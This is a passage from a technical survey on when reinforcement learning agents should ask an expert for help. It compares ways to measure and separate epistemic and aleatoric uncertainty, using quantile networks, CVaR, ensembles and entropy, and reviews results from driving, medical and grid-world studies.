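where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent that distribution by its *quantiles*. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that the agent falls below on 10% of runs. Their network has N outputs for every action, each estimating the quantile at a fixed position. With 20 outputs, the positions are 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%.

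Each output learns its own quantile because the training penalty differs for overestimates and underestimates. For the 2.5% quantile, the penalty is 0.975 for each point the estimate is too high and 0.025 for each point it is too low. The estimate keeps falling until about 2.5% of returns lie below it, where the upward and downward corrections balance. Squared error penalizes both directions equally and leads to the average.

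Suppose a safe crossing of the ice gives a return of 9 and a slip, which has the usual 5% chance, gives −20. If the network has learned well, its lowest output is −20 and the other 19 are 9. With only five outputs, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, all five would be 9 and the slip would disappear from the estimate. The network in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes the quantile's position as an extra input instead of fixing it in advance, so the agent can query it for the 1% quantile, or any other, without a separate output for each.

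Neither method came from research on asking for help. Dabney and colleagues wanted higher scores in Atari games, and their agent still chose the action with the highest average return. They caution that the learned distribution describes randomness in the returns and is not designed to capture the agent's uncertainty about its value estimate. In the robot's unfamiliar corridor, a quantile network will still output a full set of quantiles, no matter how little data they are based on.

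### The worst few outcomes

Once it has the quantiles, the agent can consider only the worst outcomes. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst α of outcomes, where α is a chosen percentage. At α = 10%, the CVaR is 5 at the loading dock and −27 on the ramp by the canal. An agent that asks when the CVaR falls below 0 would ask on the ramp but not at the dock.

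An implicit quantile network makes this easy to compute. Abouelazm and colleagues draw positions between 0 and 1, multiply them by α so they all fall in the lower tail, and average the network's outputs at those positions. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples the upper tail instead, because its network predicts costs and high costs are the bad outcomes.

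The result depends heavily on α. For the icy crossing it is −20 at α = 5%, where only the slips count. At 10%, half of the counted outcomes are safe crossings and the CVaR rises to −5.5. At 100% it is the average, 7.55. A designer who worries about rare accidents needs a small α, but then the agent has few outcomes to learn from. Out of a thousand crossings, the worst 5% are 50 and the worst 1% are only ten. Abouelazm and colleagues note that learned risk measures of this kind are especially noisy at the start of training, which is also when the robot has the most accidents.

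CVaR also doesn't distinguish danger from ordinary low returns. A long, safe delivery can have a low CVaR because of many small penalties for battery use. But CVaR stays low when failure is certain, a case that variance misses because the return no longer varies. Abouelazm and colleagues base their aleatoric trigger on the variance within the lower tail. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also measures aleatoric uncertainty there, but uses CVaR to choose actions.

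The lower tail of the return distribution is a better guide to when an agent should call someone than the whole spread, since people mostly want to hear about possible accidents. But HULA, the clearest example of asking for help based on return variance, uses the whole spread, so we can't learn from its grid experiments how many unnecessary calls a lower-tail trigger would prevent.

### When the agent cannot see enough

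In the earlier junction example, the run ended with +10 in 80% of cases and −10 in the rest. Suppose this happens because the campus has two junctions that look the same to the robot's camera. Turning left leads to the delivery door at one and down a staircase at the other, and 80% of the robot's visits are to the one with the door. Turning left always has the same outcome at a given junction, but a robot that always turns left and can't tell the junctions apart gets returns with an average of 6 and a variance of 64.

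An agent in this position faces *partial observability*, meaning that its observation doesn't fully determine its state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the similar example of a robot that can tell a corridor from a T-junction but may not know which one it has reached. The simplest approach is to assume that each observation is a state. According to the survey, Q-learning may then never settle on stable values, although small violations of this assumption usually do little harm. So a robot that confuses its two junctions may have an unreliable Q-value as well as a high variance, and HULA's estimate depends on both Q and M.

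Abouelazm and colleagues would count this uncertainty as aleatoric, like that of a junction with a blocked view. But the label applies only while the robot has its present camera and no memory, because a better camera, or a note of which building it last passed, could reduce the uncertainty.

Researchers had already tried that second remedy in the early 1990s. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early algorithms for handling observations that look alike but call for different actions. One learned to identify the ambiguous states and avoid them, while the other built up a short-term memory to tell them apart. The robot could also ask an expert, but it doesn't need to if it can work out where it is from its own recent route.

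When a robot decides whether to ask for help, what the expert can see matters more than whether the uncertainty is labeled epistemic or aleatoric. At the two look-alike junctions, an expert who knows the building can send the robot the right way every time. If the junction were really a gamble, with an 80% chance of success for anyone who tried it, the expert could not do any better. The return variance would be 64 in both cases, so the robot can't distinguish them by variance alone.

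He and colleagues provide some evidence that help can work well when the robot's view is limited, although their trigger measures uncertainty about the next movement rather than the spread of returns. In their cup-stacking task, the robot had to place one cup inside another using three camera views. It always picked up the first cup, but without help it never got it into the second. With help on an average of 5.4 of the task's roughly 148 steps, it always succeeded. It mostly asked for help while lining up the cups. He and colleagues had expected partial observability to be the hardest of the problems they studied, because the robot cannot make the right decision from what it observes. This task needed the least help of their three simulated tasks, though partial observability may well be the hardest problem for the robot.

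However, the expert needs a better view than the robot. A remote operator who sees only the robot's camera feed may be just as unsure which junction it shows, unless the operator remembers the route. And if the robot keeps the same sensors and has no memory, today's answer won't help it identify the junction tomorrow. It will have to ask on every visit, so for a place on its daily route, an extra camera or a painted sign on the wall could soon be cheaper than the expert's time.

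## Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately

The robot needs separate measures of epistemic uncertainty in the new corridor and aleatoric uncertainty on the ice. It can get both from an ensemble in which each member predicts the average and spread of the return.

### Splitting the variance of a return

Suppose the robot picks one member at random and then draws a return from that member's predicted distribution. The variance of the result has two parts:

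total variance = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it averages the randomness that each member predicts. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty, because it grows as the members' predictions diverge. Statisticians call this split the law of total variance. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of models that analyze pulse signals, computes the same two terms with dropout.

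If two members predict average returns of 10 and 2, each with a variance of 4, the mean of the variances is 4. The two averages each lie 4 away from their midpoint of 6, so their variance is 16, and the total variance is 4 + 16 = 20. If both members instead predict an average of 6 and a variance of 20, the total is 20 + 0 = 20. An agent that looked only at the overall average and the total variance could not tell these cases apart. But the first case might occur in the new corridor, where more experience would show which member is closer to the truth, while in the second case both members predict that returns vary widely.

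The total can be divided in more than one way. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) use networks that predict quantiles. They measure how much the networks disagree about each quantile and average the results to get the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part, they average each quantile across the networks and take the variance of those averages. These two parts also add up to the total.

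The two methods give different answers when members disagree about the spread. Suppose the robot comes to a polished floor that may or may not be slippery. One member predicts quantiles of 6 and 6, which means no randomness, and the other predicts 2 and 10. Both averages are 6, so the first method gives 8 aleatoric and 0 epistemic. Clements and colleagues' method gives 4 of each. Their answer seems better, because the members disagree about whether the floor is slippery, and that is a lack of knowledge.

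### Splitting the entropy of a choice

Some agents have a policy that gives each action a probability. The usual measure of uncertainty is then the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits if the policy always picks the same action and 1 bit if it is evenly divided between two. For an ensemble of policies,

entropy of the averaged policy = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much the choice of member affects the choice of action. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived an early split of this kind in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) and used a similar one to make reinforcement learning safer.

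If two ensemble members both choose left or right with equal probability, the averaged policy has 1 bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If one member always goes left and the other always goes right, the averaged policy is the same, but the entropy is all epistemic. If one member goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%, the averaged policy still has 1 bit of entropy, of which about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

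High entropy therefore doesn't always mean that the agent lacks knowledge. In the open square, where both paths reach the door equally fast, a well-trained policy may go left or right equally often, and a trigger based on its entropy would keep asking for help that the robot doesn't need. The first term also doesn't measure how random the world is, although researchers often label it aleatoric. On the ice, the policy may have zero entropy because there is only one sensible way forward, but the robot may still slip.

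A single policy gives only the total uncertainty, which can't be split into epistemic and aleatoric parts afterwards. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no function of one predictive distribution can distinguish the two.

### Ensemble quantile networks

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, built a driving agent that estimates both kinds of uncertainty. The agent uses an ensemble of ten members, each of which predicts the whole distribution of returns and includes a fixed random network of the kind Osband and colleagues proposed. The agent controls a simulated truck that must cross a junction where obstacles block part of the view. It earns +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss.

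The agent averages the ensemble members' quantiles and takes the variance of the result as its aleatoric estimate. Its epistemic estimate is the variance of the members' average returns. If either estimate exceeds its threshold, a simple backup rule takes over and stops the truck before the junction, provided it can still brake in time. If neither does, the truck carries out the agent's choice. These experiments include no human or simulated expert, so they test when the agent should hand over control but not what a person would do after taking over.

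The table shows results in dense traffic, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test drives each. The thresholds are standard deviations of the return.

| Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

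Tightening the aleatoric threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the last collisions but added about 24 seconds to each crossing. Adding an epistemic threshold instead also removed them, but added less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the agent never learns much about them. But the difference is only about three collisions per 1,000 drives, and the other cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more common.

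In another test, the other cars drove at up to 25 metres per second, compared with at most 15 in training. The truck started close to the junction with a clear view, so the obstacles added no randomness. With a strict enough epistemic threshold, collisions did not increase as the cars got faster. An earlier version of the agent, which had the ensemble but no quantiles, also avoided nearly all collisions, but it ran out of time more often.

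That version failed to recognise the fast cars when it had too few members or when its fixed random networks had too little influence. These settings made little difference in ordinary traffic, so a designer who tested the agent only there could easily miss a poor epistemic estimate.

Hoel and colleagues' two estimates also don't always add up to the total variance. On the polished floor, the aleatoric estimate would be 4 and the epistemic estimate 0, although the total is 8. The missing 4 is the disagreement about how slippery the floor is, and neither threshold accounts for it.

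### Four estimators in unfamiliar states

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways to add uncertainty estimates to a DQN. Two of them, dropout and an ensemble, used networks that each predicted an average and a spread. A third, deep kernel learning, converts a state into a list of features and applies a Gaussian process to them, so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

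The fourth, PostNet, estimates how densely the training data cover the area around a state and turns this into an amount of evidence n. It then blends the network's prediction χ with a very vague starting guess χ₀, which counts as one unit of evidence:

(χ₀ + nχ) / (1 + n)

With n = 99, the network's prediction has 99% of the weight. When n is close to zero, the vague guess has nearly all the weight and the epistemic uncertainty is high.

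The researchers trained agents on Cartpole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, then replaced the states with random noise. They checked whether the epistemic estimate was higher for the noise than for normal states. Deep kernel learning and PostNet detected the noise very well, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly. During training, only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell as it should. The other methods' estimates rose or never settled, in line with Osband and colleagues' earlier proof about dropout.

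These results look bad for ensembles, but Hoel and colleagues' ensemble handled fast cars well. One possible reason is that it used fixed random networks, which Charpentier and colleagues' ensemble apparently didn't have.

Charpentier and colleagues also added smaller disturbances to the states, to the actions and to how the environment responds. Deep kernel learning and PostNet reliably gave higher epistemic uncertainty when the states were disturbed. Disturbed actions were the hardest case for all four methods, which makes sense because when a robot has a faulty wheel motor, its camera may still show a familiar corridor.

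However, a method can detect unfamiliar states without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate them. The noise test used only the epistemic estimates, so it can't show whether the aleatoric estimates would have risen too. There is some evidence that the two estimates differ in the other three methods, since agents that chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty learned faster and coped better with disturbances than agents that sampled from their aleatoric uncertainty.

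### Doses for septic patients

A doctor could learn different things from the two estimates. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021), Festor, Luise and colleagues applied the method of Clements and colleagues to an agent that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent learned from past intensive-care records, which the researchers simplified to 752 patient states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses.

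The estimates were first checked in two grid worlds. In one, nothing was random, but the agent kept only 1% of its experiences from the central square, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was high there. In the other, wind pushed the agent towards a cliff 20% of the time, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could still do the most damage.

In the hospital data, epistemic uncertainty was high only for rarely visited patient states. Festor and colleagues propose that doctors give little weight to a recommendation when epistemic uncertainty is high. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, the agent has enough data on similar patients, but the outcome is hard to predict, so the doctor should watch the patient closely.

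This is a sensible way to use the two numbers, but the study is a proof of concept. The interface for doctors is only a sketch. The researchers could check the aleatoric estimate only in the grid worlds, because nobody knows the true amount of randomness in a patient's recovery.

### How each estimate affects the other

On the ice, a safe crossing returns 9 and a slip returns −20, and the variance of the return is about 40. If each member of an ensemble learned from its own ten crossings, the variance between their averages would be about 40/10 = 4, and after 1,000 crossings each, about 0.04. In a corridor where every run returned the same amount, ten visits could be enough for the members to agree almost completely.

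So after the same number of visits, the epistemic estimate is higher where outcomes are more random. The higher estimate is justified, because ten crossings are too few to learn the slip rate (there is a 60% chance of seeing no slip). But it means an agent that asks for help when its ensemble members disagree will make many of its early requests in noisy places.

The effect can also be permanent. With a fixed learning rate α, each new outcome keeps shifting the estimate, and the estimate's variance settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of the return. For α = 0.1 on the ice, the estimate's variance stays at about 2.1 however often the robot crosses. The estimates of ensemble members that learn from different crossings will keep differing by about that much. If the threshold is 1, the robot will never stop asking for help, even though the ensemble is supposed to measure only lack of knowledge.

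Randomness can also reduce the data an agent collects. In Festor and colleagues' windy grid, the agent fell off the cliff so often that it rarely reached some of the later squares, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was higher there.

Epistemic uncertainty can also distort the aleatoric estimate. In an unfamiliar state, a quantile network's outputs are partly guesswork, so differences between them can be mistaken for randomness. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty when data are scarce. They instead use the covariance between two networks' quantiles. The networks are unlikely to make the same errors, so the covariance mainly reflects the spread that both predict.

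They tested this in a small grid with a cliff, where the route along the edge had an average return of 4.8 but a 5% chance of a fall on each windy square. A longer, safe route always returned 4. Of two equally risk-averse agents, one used the biased estimate and the other used the covariance. Both eventually chose the safe route, but the agent with the biased estimate overestimated the randomness, took longer to find that route and fell more often before it did.

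Even a corrected estimate can be misleading where the robot has no data. Clements and colleagues' method then counts all the variance as epistemic, so the aleatoric part can be close to zero in a place the robot has never visited. The place may still be unsafe, since the robot has no evidence yet about how random it is.

Their epistemic estimate is also incomplete. It covers only the next step, not the whole return, because the agent learns from its own prediction of the next state's value. At a familiar door that leads into the new wing, the estimate could be low even though the robot knows nothing about what comes after.

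### Do the estimates really differ?

Most of the evidence on this comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty of twelve methods into epistemic and aleatoric parts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two parts is 1 when both put the images in the same order. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, so in practice the two parts measured nearly the same thing.

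Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate estimators, one that measured distance from the training data and one that used an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. But the distance method had been trained on the same kind and strength of image distortion used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was stronger.

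Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be strongly correlated even when they come from different methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used a different method for each and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between them in one model.

De Jong and colleagues object that correlation between the two estimates is the wrong test. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), they argue that two accurate estimates should rise together if the noisy inputs are also the unfamiliar ones. The group proposes instead that each estimate should follow the true uncertainty of its own kind and should not respond to changes in the other kind. *Not Just How Much, But Where* found that one pretrained model clearly failed the second condition. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, compared with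 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

This objection is right, and it also applies to low correlations. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that its model's estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are less correlated than those from standard training, but two estimates can be uncorrelated because one measures nothing useful. In one set of runs in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty*, the correlation between the two estimates was only about 0.2, but the epistemic estimate's correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03.

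*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The model's epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones, while its aleatoric estimate was about the same for both. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between human annotators, but only when the model could learn from their labels. A delivery robot has no such labels for the randomness of its returns.

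De Jong and colleagues' test also requires the true uncertainty, which is rarely available. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) address this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* with 13 partly artificial datasets for which they can calculate it, but these datasets are fixed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods of splitting uncertainty assume independent examples from one unchanging source, an assumption that doesn't generally hold for an agent that acts over many steps. For instance, a robot that learns to avoid the ice collects less data about it.

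### Where the boundary lies

Some researchers doubt that there is a single correct way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the field uses the two terms for too many different quantities. "Epistemic" may refer to the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, to uncertainty about a network's weights, or to the mutual information in the formula above. With limited data, the mutual information is only an estimate of the first quantity, and it can be very inaccurate. For example, if all the members of an ensemble make the same wrong prediction, the mutual information is zero even though the ensemble still has a lot to learn.

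One recommended approach starts with the decision the agent faces and a loss that measures how bad a mistake would be. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent expects even if it takes the best action given its beliefs. This uncertainty is the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when it is log loss. The reducible part is how much the agent expects new data to lower that loss.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what the designer puts in the model. Lu and colleagues treat the environment as random, to represent the designer's uncertainty about it. In their coin example, they treat the result of a toss as chance, but a designer who also modelled the speed and angle of the throw could treat part of it as something to learn.

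A thermometer could make the same kind of difference for the robot. Suppose 40 of its 50 slips happened on the 250 coldest crossings and the other ten on the remaining 750. The slip rate is then 16% in the first group and 1.3% in the second. By the law of total variance, the difference between the groups accounts for about 3.4 of the original variance of 40. All 40 looks irreducible until the robot has a thermometer, which lets it learn to predict that 3.4 and leaves about 36.6.

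Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty still helps in deciding which new data to collect. Mutual information is a poor measure of what an agent could eventually learn, but they explain that it often works for this purpose because it approximates how much the agent will learn about its own weights from the next few observations.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that is forced to decide. But an agent that can ask for help can use a rough split between the two kinds to judge whether more experience is likely to help. For that purpose, whether the epistemic estimate falls as the agent gains experience matters more than whether the two parts add up exactly. Designers can check this before deployment by plotting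 the estimate against the number of visits, as Festor and colleagues did with their patient data.

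## Using both signals in one request rule

A robot that measures both kinds of uncertainty has two numbers at every step with which to decide whether to ask the expert or carry on. The simplest rule is to ask when either number is above its own threshold. Another is to add the numbers and ask when the total is above a single threshold.

These rules can disagree. Suppose both uncertainties are on the same scale, each has a threshold of 0.5, and the threshold for the sum is 0.8. In the new corridor, the robot has 0.6 of epistemic uncertainty and 0.1 of aleatoric. It asks for help under the either-signal rule but drives on under the sum rule, because the total is 0.7. If both uncertainties are 0.45, the total is 0.9, so it asks only under the sum rule. Designers can also keep the two uncertainties separate and use each to trigger a different response, such as collecting data in the corridor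 and calling a person at the ice.

### Asking when either signal is high

Abouelazm and colleagues use the either-signal rule in their driving agent, which learns to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The agent receives a camera image, a laser scan of its surroundings, and its own speed and acceleration. It controls only the accelerator and brake, and a separate program steers.

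Its network has several heads on a shared base, and each head predicts the whole distribution of returns for every action. At each step of training, the agent does the following:

1. For every action, each head computes the CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. The agent intends to take the action with the highest CVaR, averaged over the heads.
2. For the epistemic signal, it measures how much the heads' CVaR estimates vary for each action, and averages this over all the actions.
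3. For the aleatoric signal, it looks only at the intended action. It averages the heads' predictions for each of the lower quantiles and takes the variance of those averages.
4. It compares each signal with a percentile of that signal's own recent values, and asks the expert if either is higher.

Abouelazm and colleagues treat lack of knowledge as a property of the whole situation, so the epistemic signal covers every action. The aleatoric signal measures risk, which depends on what the agent is about to do. At a fork with the canal ramp on the left and a footpath on the right, the delivery robot's aleatoric signal would be high only if the robot were about to go left.

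They also tried an epistemic signal that compares the heads' whole distributions, using the average distance between matching quantiles. If head A predicts three quantiles of −10, 5 and 9, head B predicts −2, 5 and 9, and head C predicts −10, 5 and 17, then A is the same distance, 8/3, from both B and C. But if CVaR covers the worst third of outcomes, A and C both have a CVaR of −10, while B's is −2. The CVaR version of the signal therefore ignores disagreement about better outcomes. It gave slightly higher success rates with otherwise identical settings, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

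The percentile thresholds adjust as the agent learns, unlike a fixed threshold. But a second trigger means more requests. If each signal is above its threshold on 10% of steps, the agent asks for help on between 10% and 20% of steps, depending on how often the two coincide. An agent with two triggers can therefore outperform an agent with one simply because it gets more help.

### Commitment and cooldown

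Most agents that ask for advice receive a single action per request. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that one step of a lane change teaches the agent little about changing lanes, and that an agent free to ask at every step may soon use up its budget. Their expert therefore drives for a fixed number of steps after each request, called the *commitment*. During the *cooldown* that follows, the agent cannot ask for help and has to drive by itself.

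The expert is CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program with access to the position of every vehicle, including those the agent cannot see. It helps only during training. Afterwards, the agent drives alone through three junctions it has never encountered. The table gives the share of successful crossings with traffic at 75% and 100% of the simulator's capacity, averaged over three training runs. The advice budget is 50% of training unless a row lists a different one.

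| Setting | Success, 75% traffic | Success, 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Commitment 1, cooldown 1 | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Commitment 5, cooldown 5 | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Commitment 20, cooldown 10 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| Commitment 10, cooldown 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 and 5, budget 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 and 5, budget 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Advice given one step at a time barely helped, but advice given five steps at a time raised success by 6.5 and 5.4 percentage points. Both schedules let the expert control the agent for at most half of the steps while help is available, so the length of each stretch probably matters as well as the total. The standard deviations are mostly between three and nine points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

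With a budget of 75%, the agent did worse than with no expert. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the agent relying too much on the expert. Bennetot and colleagues' puzzle-solving agent had a similar problem when an expert made every second move.

One remedy is to let the agent end the commitment early. At each step, it uses its heads' CVaR estimates to compute the probability P that its own action is better than the expert's. It takes back control when

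P > λρᵗ,

where t is the number of steps the expert has driven, λ is a starting level of confidence, and ρ is a number below 1 that lowers the bar over time. Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.9, and the CVaR estimates average 6.0 for the agent's action and 5.5 for the expert's, each with a variance of 1. The difference then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, which makes P about 0.64. The bar is 0.66 after three steps and 0.59 after four, so the agent takes over after the fourth.

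This comparison favours the agent, because its intended action is always the one with the highest average CVaR. P therefore cannot fall below 0.5, however good the expert is, and the agent always takes over once the threshold drops below 0.5. But strong disagreement between the heads moves P closer to 0.5, so the expert tends to keep control longer where the agent's epistemic uncertainty is higher. Early stopping raised success from 64.2% to 72.1% in the lighter traffic with the 75% budget, but lowered it slightly with the 50% budget.

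The cooldown would be harder to accept on a real robot than in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If the expert hands back control just before the canal ramp, the robot cannot ask for help on the ramp, no matter how high its uncertainty is. A robot beside a real canal would need an exception to the cooldown for very high uncertainty.

### What the driving results can be credited to

Abouelazm and colleagues varied the schedule, the budget and the type of epistemic signal, but they did not remove either of the two triggers in any of these comparisons. They also did not compare their agent with one that received five-step advice at random moments. The gain of five to seven points can therefore be attributed only to the method as a whole. It may come largely from watching a competent driver for several steps at a time, regardless of what prompted the request.

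They tested the aleatoric signal by itself as a trigger for stopping the car rather than for requesting help. The trained agent drove without an expert and stopped whenever the signal exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on validation drives. This raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76.1% in the lighter traffic and from 60.7% to 67.2% in the denser traffic. Timeouts count as failures, so the extra waiting evidently prevented more failures than it caused.

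In dense traffic, then, stopping added about as much as all the expert's advice had. This suggests that the spread of the worst outcomes identifies many dangerous moments, but it doesn't show that requesting help at those moments would work better than braking.

Hoel and colleagues' truck experiment is better evidence for using both signals, because adding an epistemic threshold to an aleatoric one eliminated the truck's last few collisions and added little time.

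### Adding the signals

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) add the two uncertainty estimates in *When to ASK*. Their expert is a language model. The agent asks for help only after it has finished training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and it does not learn from the answers.

The agent runs its policy network N = 100 times with dropout. Pass i gives action a the probability pᵢ(a), and p̄(a) is the average over all the passes. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates are

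Uₑ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log [pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]

Uₐ = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a)

and the agent asks when Uₑ + Uₐ reaches the threshold. But the logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the first estimate contains the term pᵢ log pᵢ, and the second contains the same term with a minus sign. In the sum they cancel, which leaves

Uₑ + Uₐ = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log p̄(a) = −Σₐ p̄(a) log p̄(a).

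Adding the two estimates gives back the entropy of the averaged policy, the total they were meant to split. The agent could compute this entropy from the averaged probabilities alone and make the same requests, so the rule does not distinguish passes that are each undecided between actions from passes that favor different actions.

Discarding the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does less harm here than it would in an agent that learns from advice. This policy never changes, so it doesn't matter whether more experience would have reduced its uncertainty. The same language model also answers every request, whatever the type of uncertainty. Asking helps only if the model's answer is better than the policy's own choice, and neither the total uncertainty nor its two parts can determine that.

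### The language model on the ice

Monteiro and colleagues tested the agent in FrozenLake, a grid where it must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. In their version the agent never slips, so every move has its intended result. Their "aleatoric" estimate therefore reflects only how evenly the policy divides its choices among the possible moves. The prompt describes the squares up to two steps away in each direction, gives the goal's position and includes the policy's choice as an "autopilot" suggestion.

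On new maps of familiar sizes, help made almost no difference. The policy reached the goal on 93% of the 6 × 6 maps and 79% of the 8 × 8 maps, both alone and with help from the largest language model, which rarely changed an action. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, changed the policy's actions more often and lowered success on the 8 × 8 maps to 71%.

The results were very different when a policy trained on 8 × 8 maps was tested on smaller ones. It almost never reached the goal alone. With help from a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, its success rate was 95% on 4 × 4 maps but fell to 58% and 68% on 7 × 7 maps. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters helped very little.

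These transfer results show that a large language model can rescue a policy that has stopped working, but they provide no evidence that selective requests are useful. The agent consulted the language model on 100% of steps in every transfer test, so a rule that ignored uncertainty and always asked would have done equally well. It is also unclear whether the tuned thresholds were used, because on the 7 × 7 transfer maps, five of the seven language models received no requests during validation and a request at every step during the test.

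In a follow-up, *ASK in the Dark*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) moved to tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The original method failed there because the language model almost never suggested a different action from the policy's. They gave the model a map of the places visited so far, a record of past moves and room to reason for a few words before answering.

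With a model of only 2 billion parameters, success in a four-room maze rose from 53% to 70%. The agent asked on 20% of steps, and the answer changed its action on only 2%. In a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 89% to 93%. Low thresholds, which made the agent ask more often, reduced the reward in both tasks. This is some evidence for selective requests, which the transfer tests could not provide.

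In the third task, the agent had to guess whether the next card would be higher or lower, and accuracy rose only from 72% to about 74%. The policy received just the current card, while the language model received the odds calculated from all the cards played so far. So the advice helped at least partly because the language model had better information.

Monteiro and colleagues argue for using total entropy rather than only its epistemic part. They reason that a language model with general knowledge might resolve aleatoric uncertainty that the policy may be unable to reduce. This is plausible and fits the earlier point about experts with a better view. But their experiments varied the prompt, the threshold and the quality of the policy, and did not test a trigger that used only the epistemic part.

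### A different remedy for each signal

If the two signals call for different responses, adding them together loses information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes four responses for a program that classifies text. When both uncertainties are low, the program decides by itself. When only epistemic uncertainty is high, it marks the case as one for which the designers should collect more data. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it sends the case to a person. When both are high, it declines to answer.

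One of its examples is a restaurant review with the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." More examples could help if the program has rarely seen such hedged praise. But if the writer was ambivalent, a person has to decide how to treat the review, because more examples won't remove the uncertainty.

A classifier can set a difficult review aside while somebody collects more data. The delivery robot in the corridor needs to act now, so it may have to call a person whichever signal is high. The designers can still use the distinction afterwards. They might schedule more training runs in the corridor, but for the ice they would do better to change the route or spread grit.

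### When the teacher is inconsistent

Celemin and Kober (2021), in *Uncertainties based queries for Interactive policy learning with evaluations and corrections*, instead used the aleatoric signal to detect situations in which the teaching was contradictory. Their agent imitates a teacher, who can take over the controls or reward or punish what the agent has just done. The epistemic signal comes from an ensemble and detects situations in which the agent has had little teaching.

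Suppose a teacher has sent the robot left three times and right twice at the same fork. The ensemble members all learned from these five lessons, so they may well agree on left, and the epistemic signal would be low. But a policy that always goes left contradicts two of the five lessons. A separate part of the network provides the aleatoric signal by learning to predict how often the policy's choice conflicts with the teacher's, and at this fork its output should approach 40%. The agent alerts the teacher if either signal is above its threshold.

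Randomness in the world doesn't trigger this signal. If the teacher always sends the robot straight across the ice, the lessons are consistent and the predicted conflict is zero, even though the robot sometimes slips.

The signal also differs from ordinary aleatoric uncertainty because more answers can reduce it. If a teacher choosing between two actions is right 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. The next answer remains unpredictable, but the agent only needs to learn which answer is more common.

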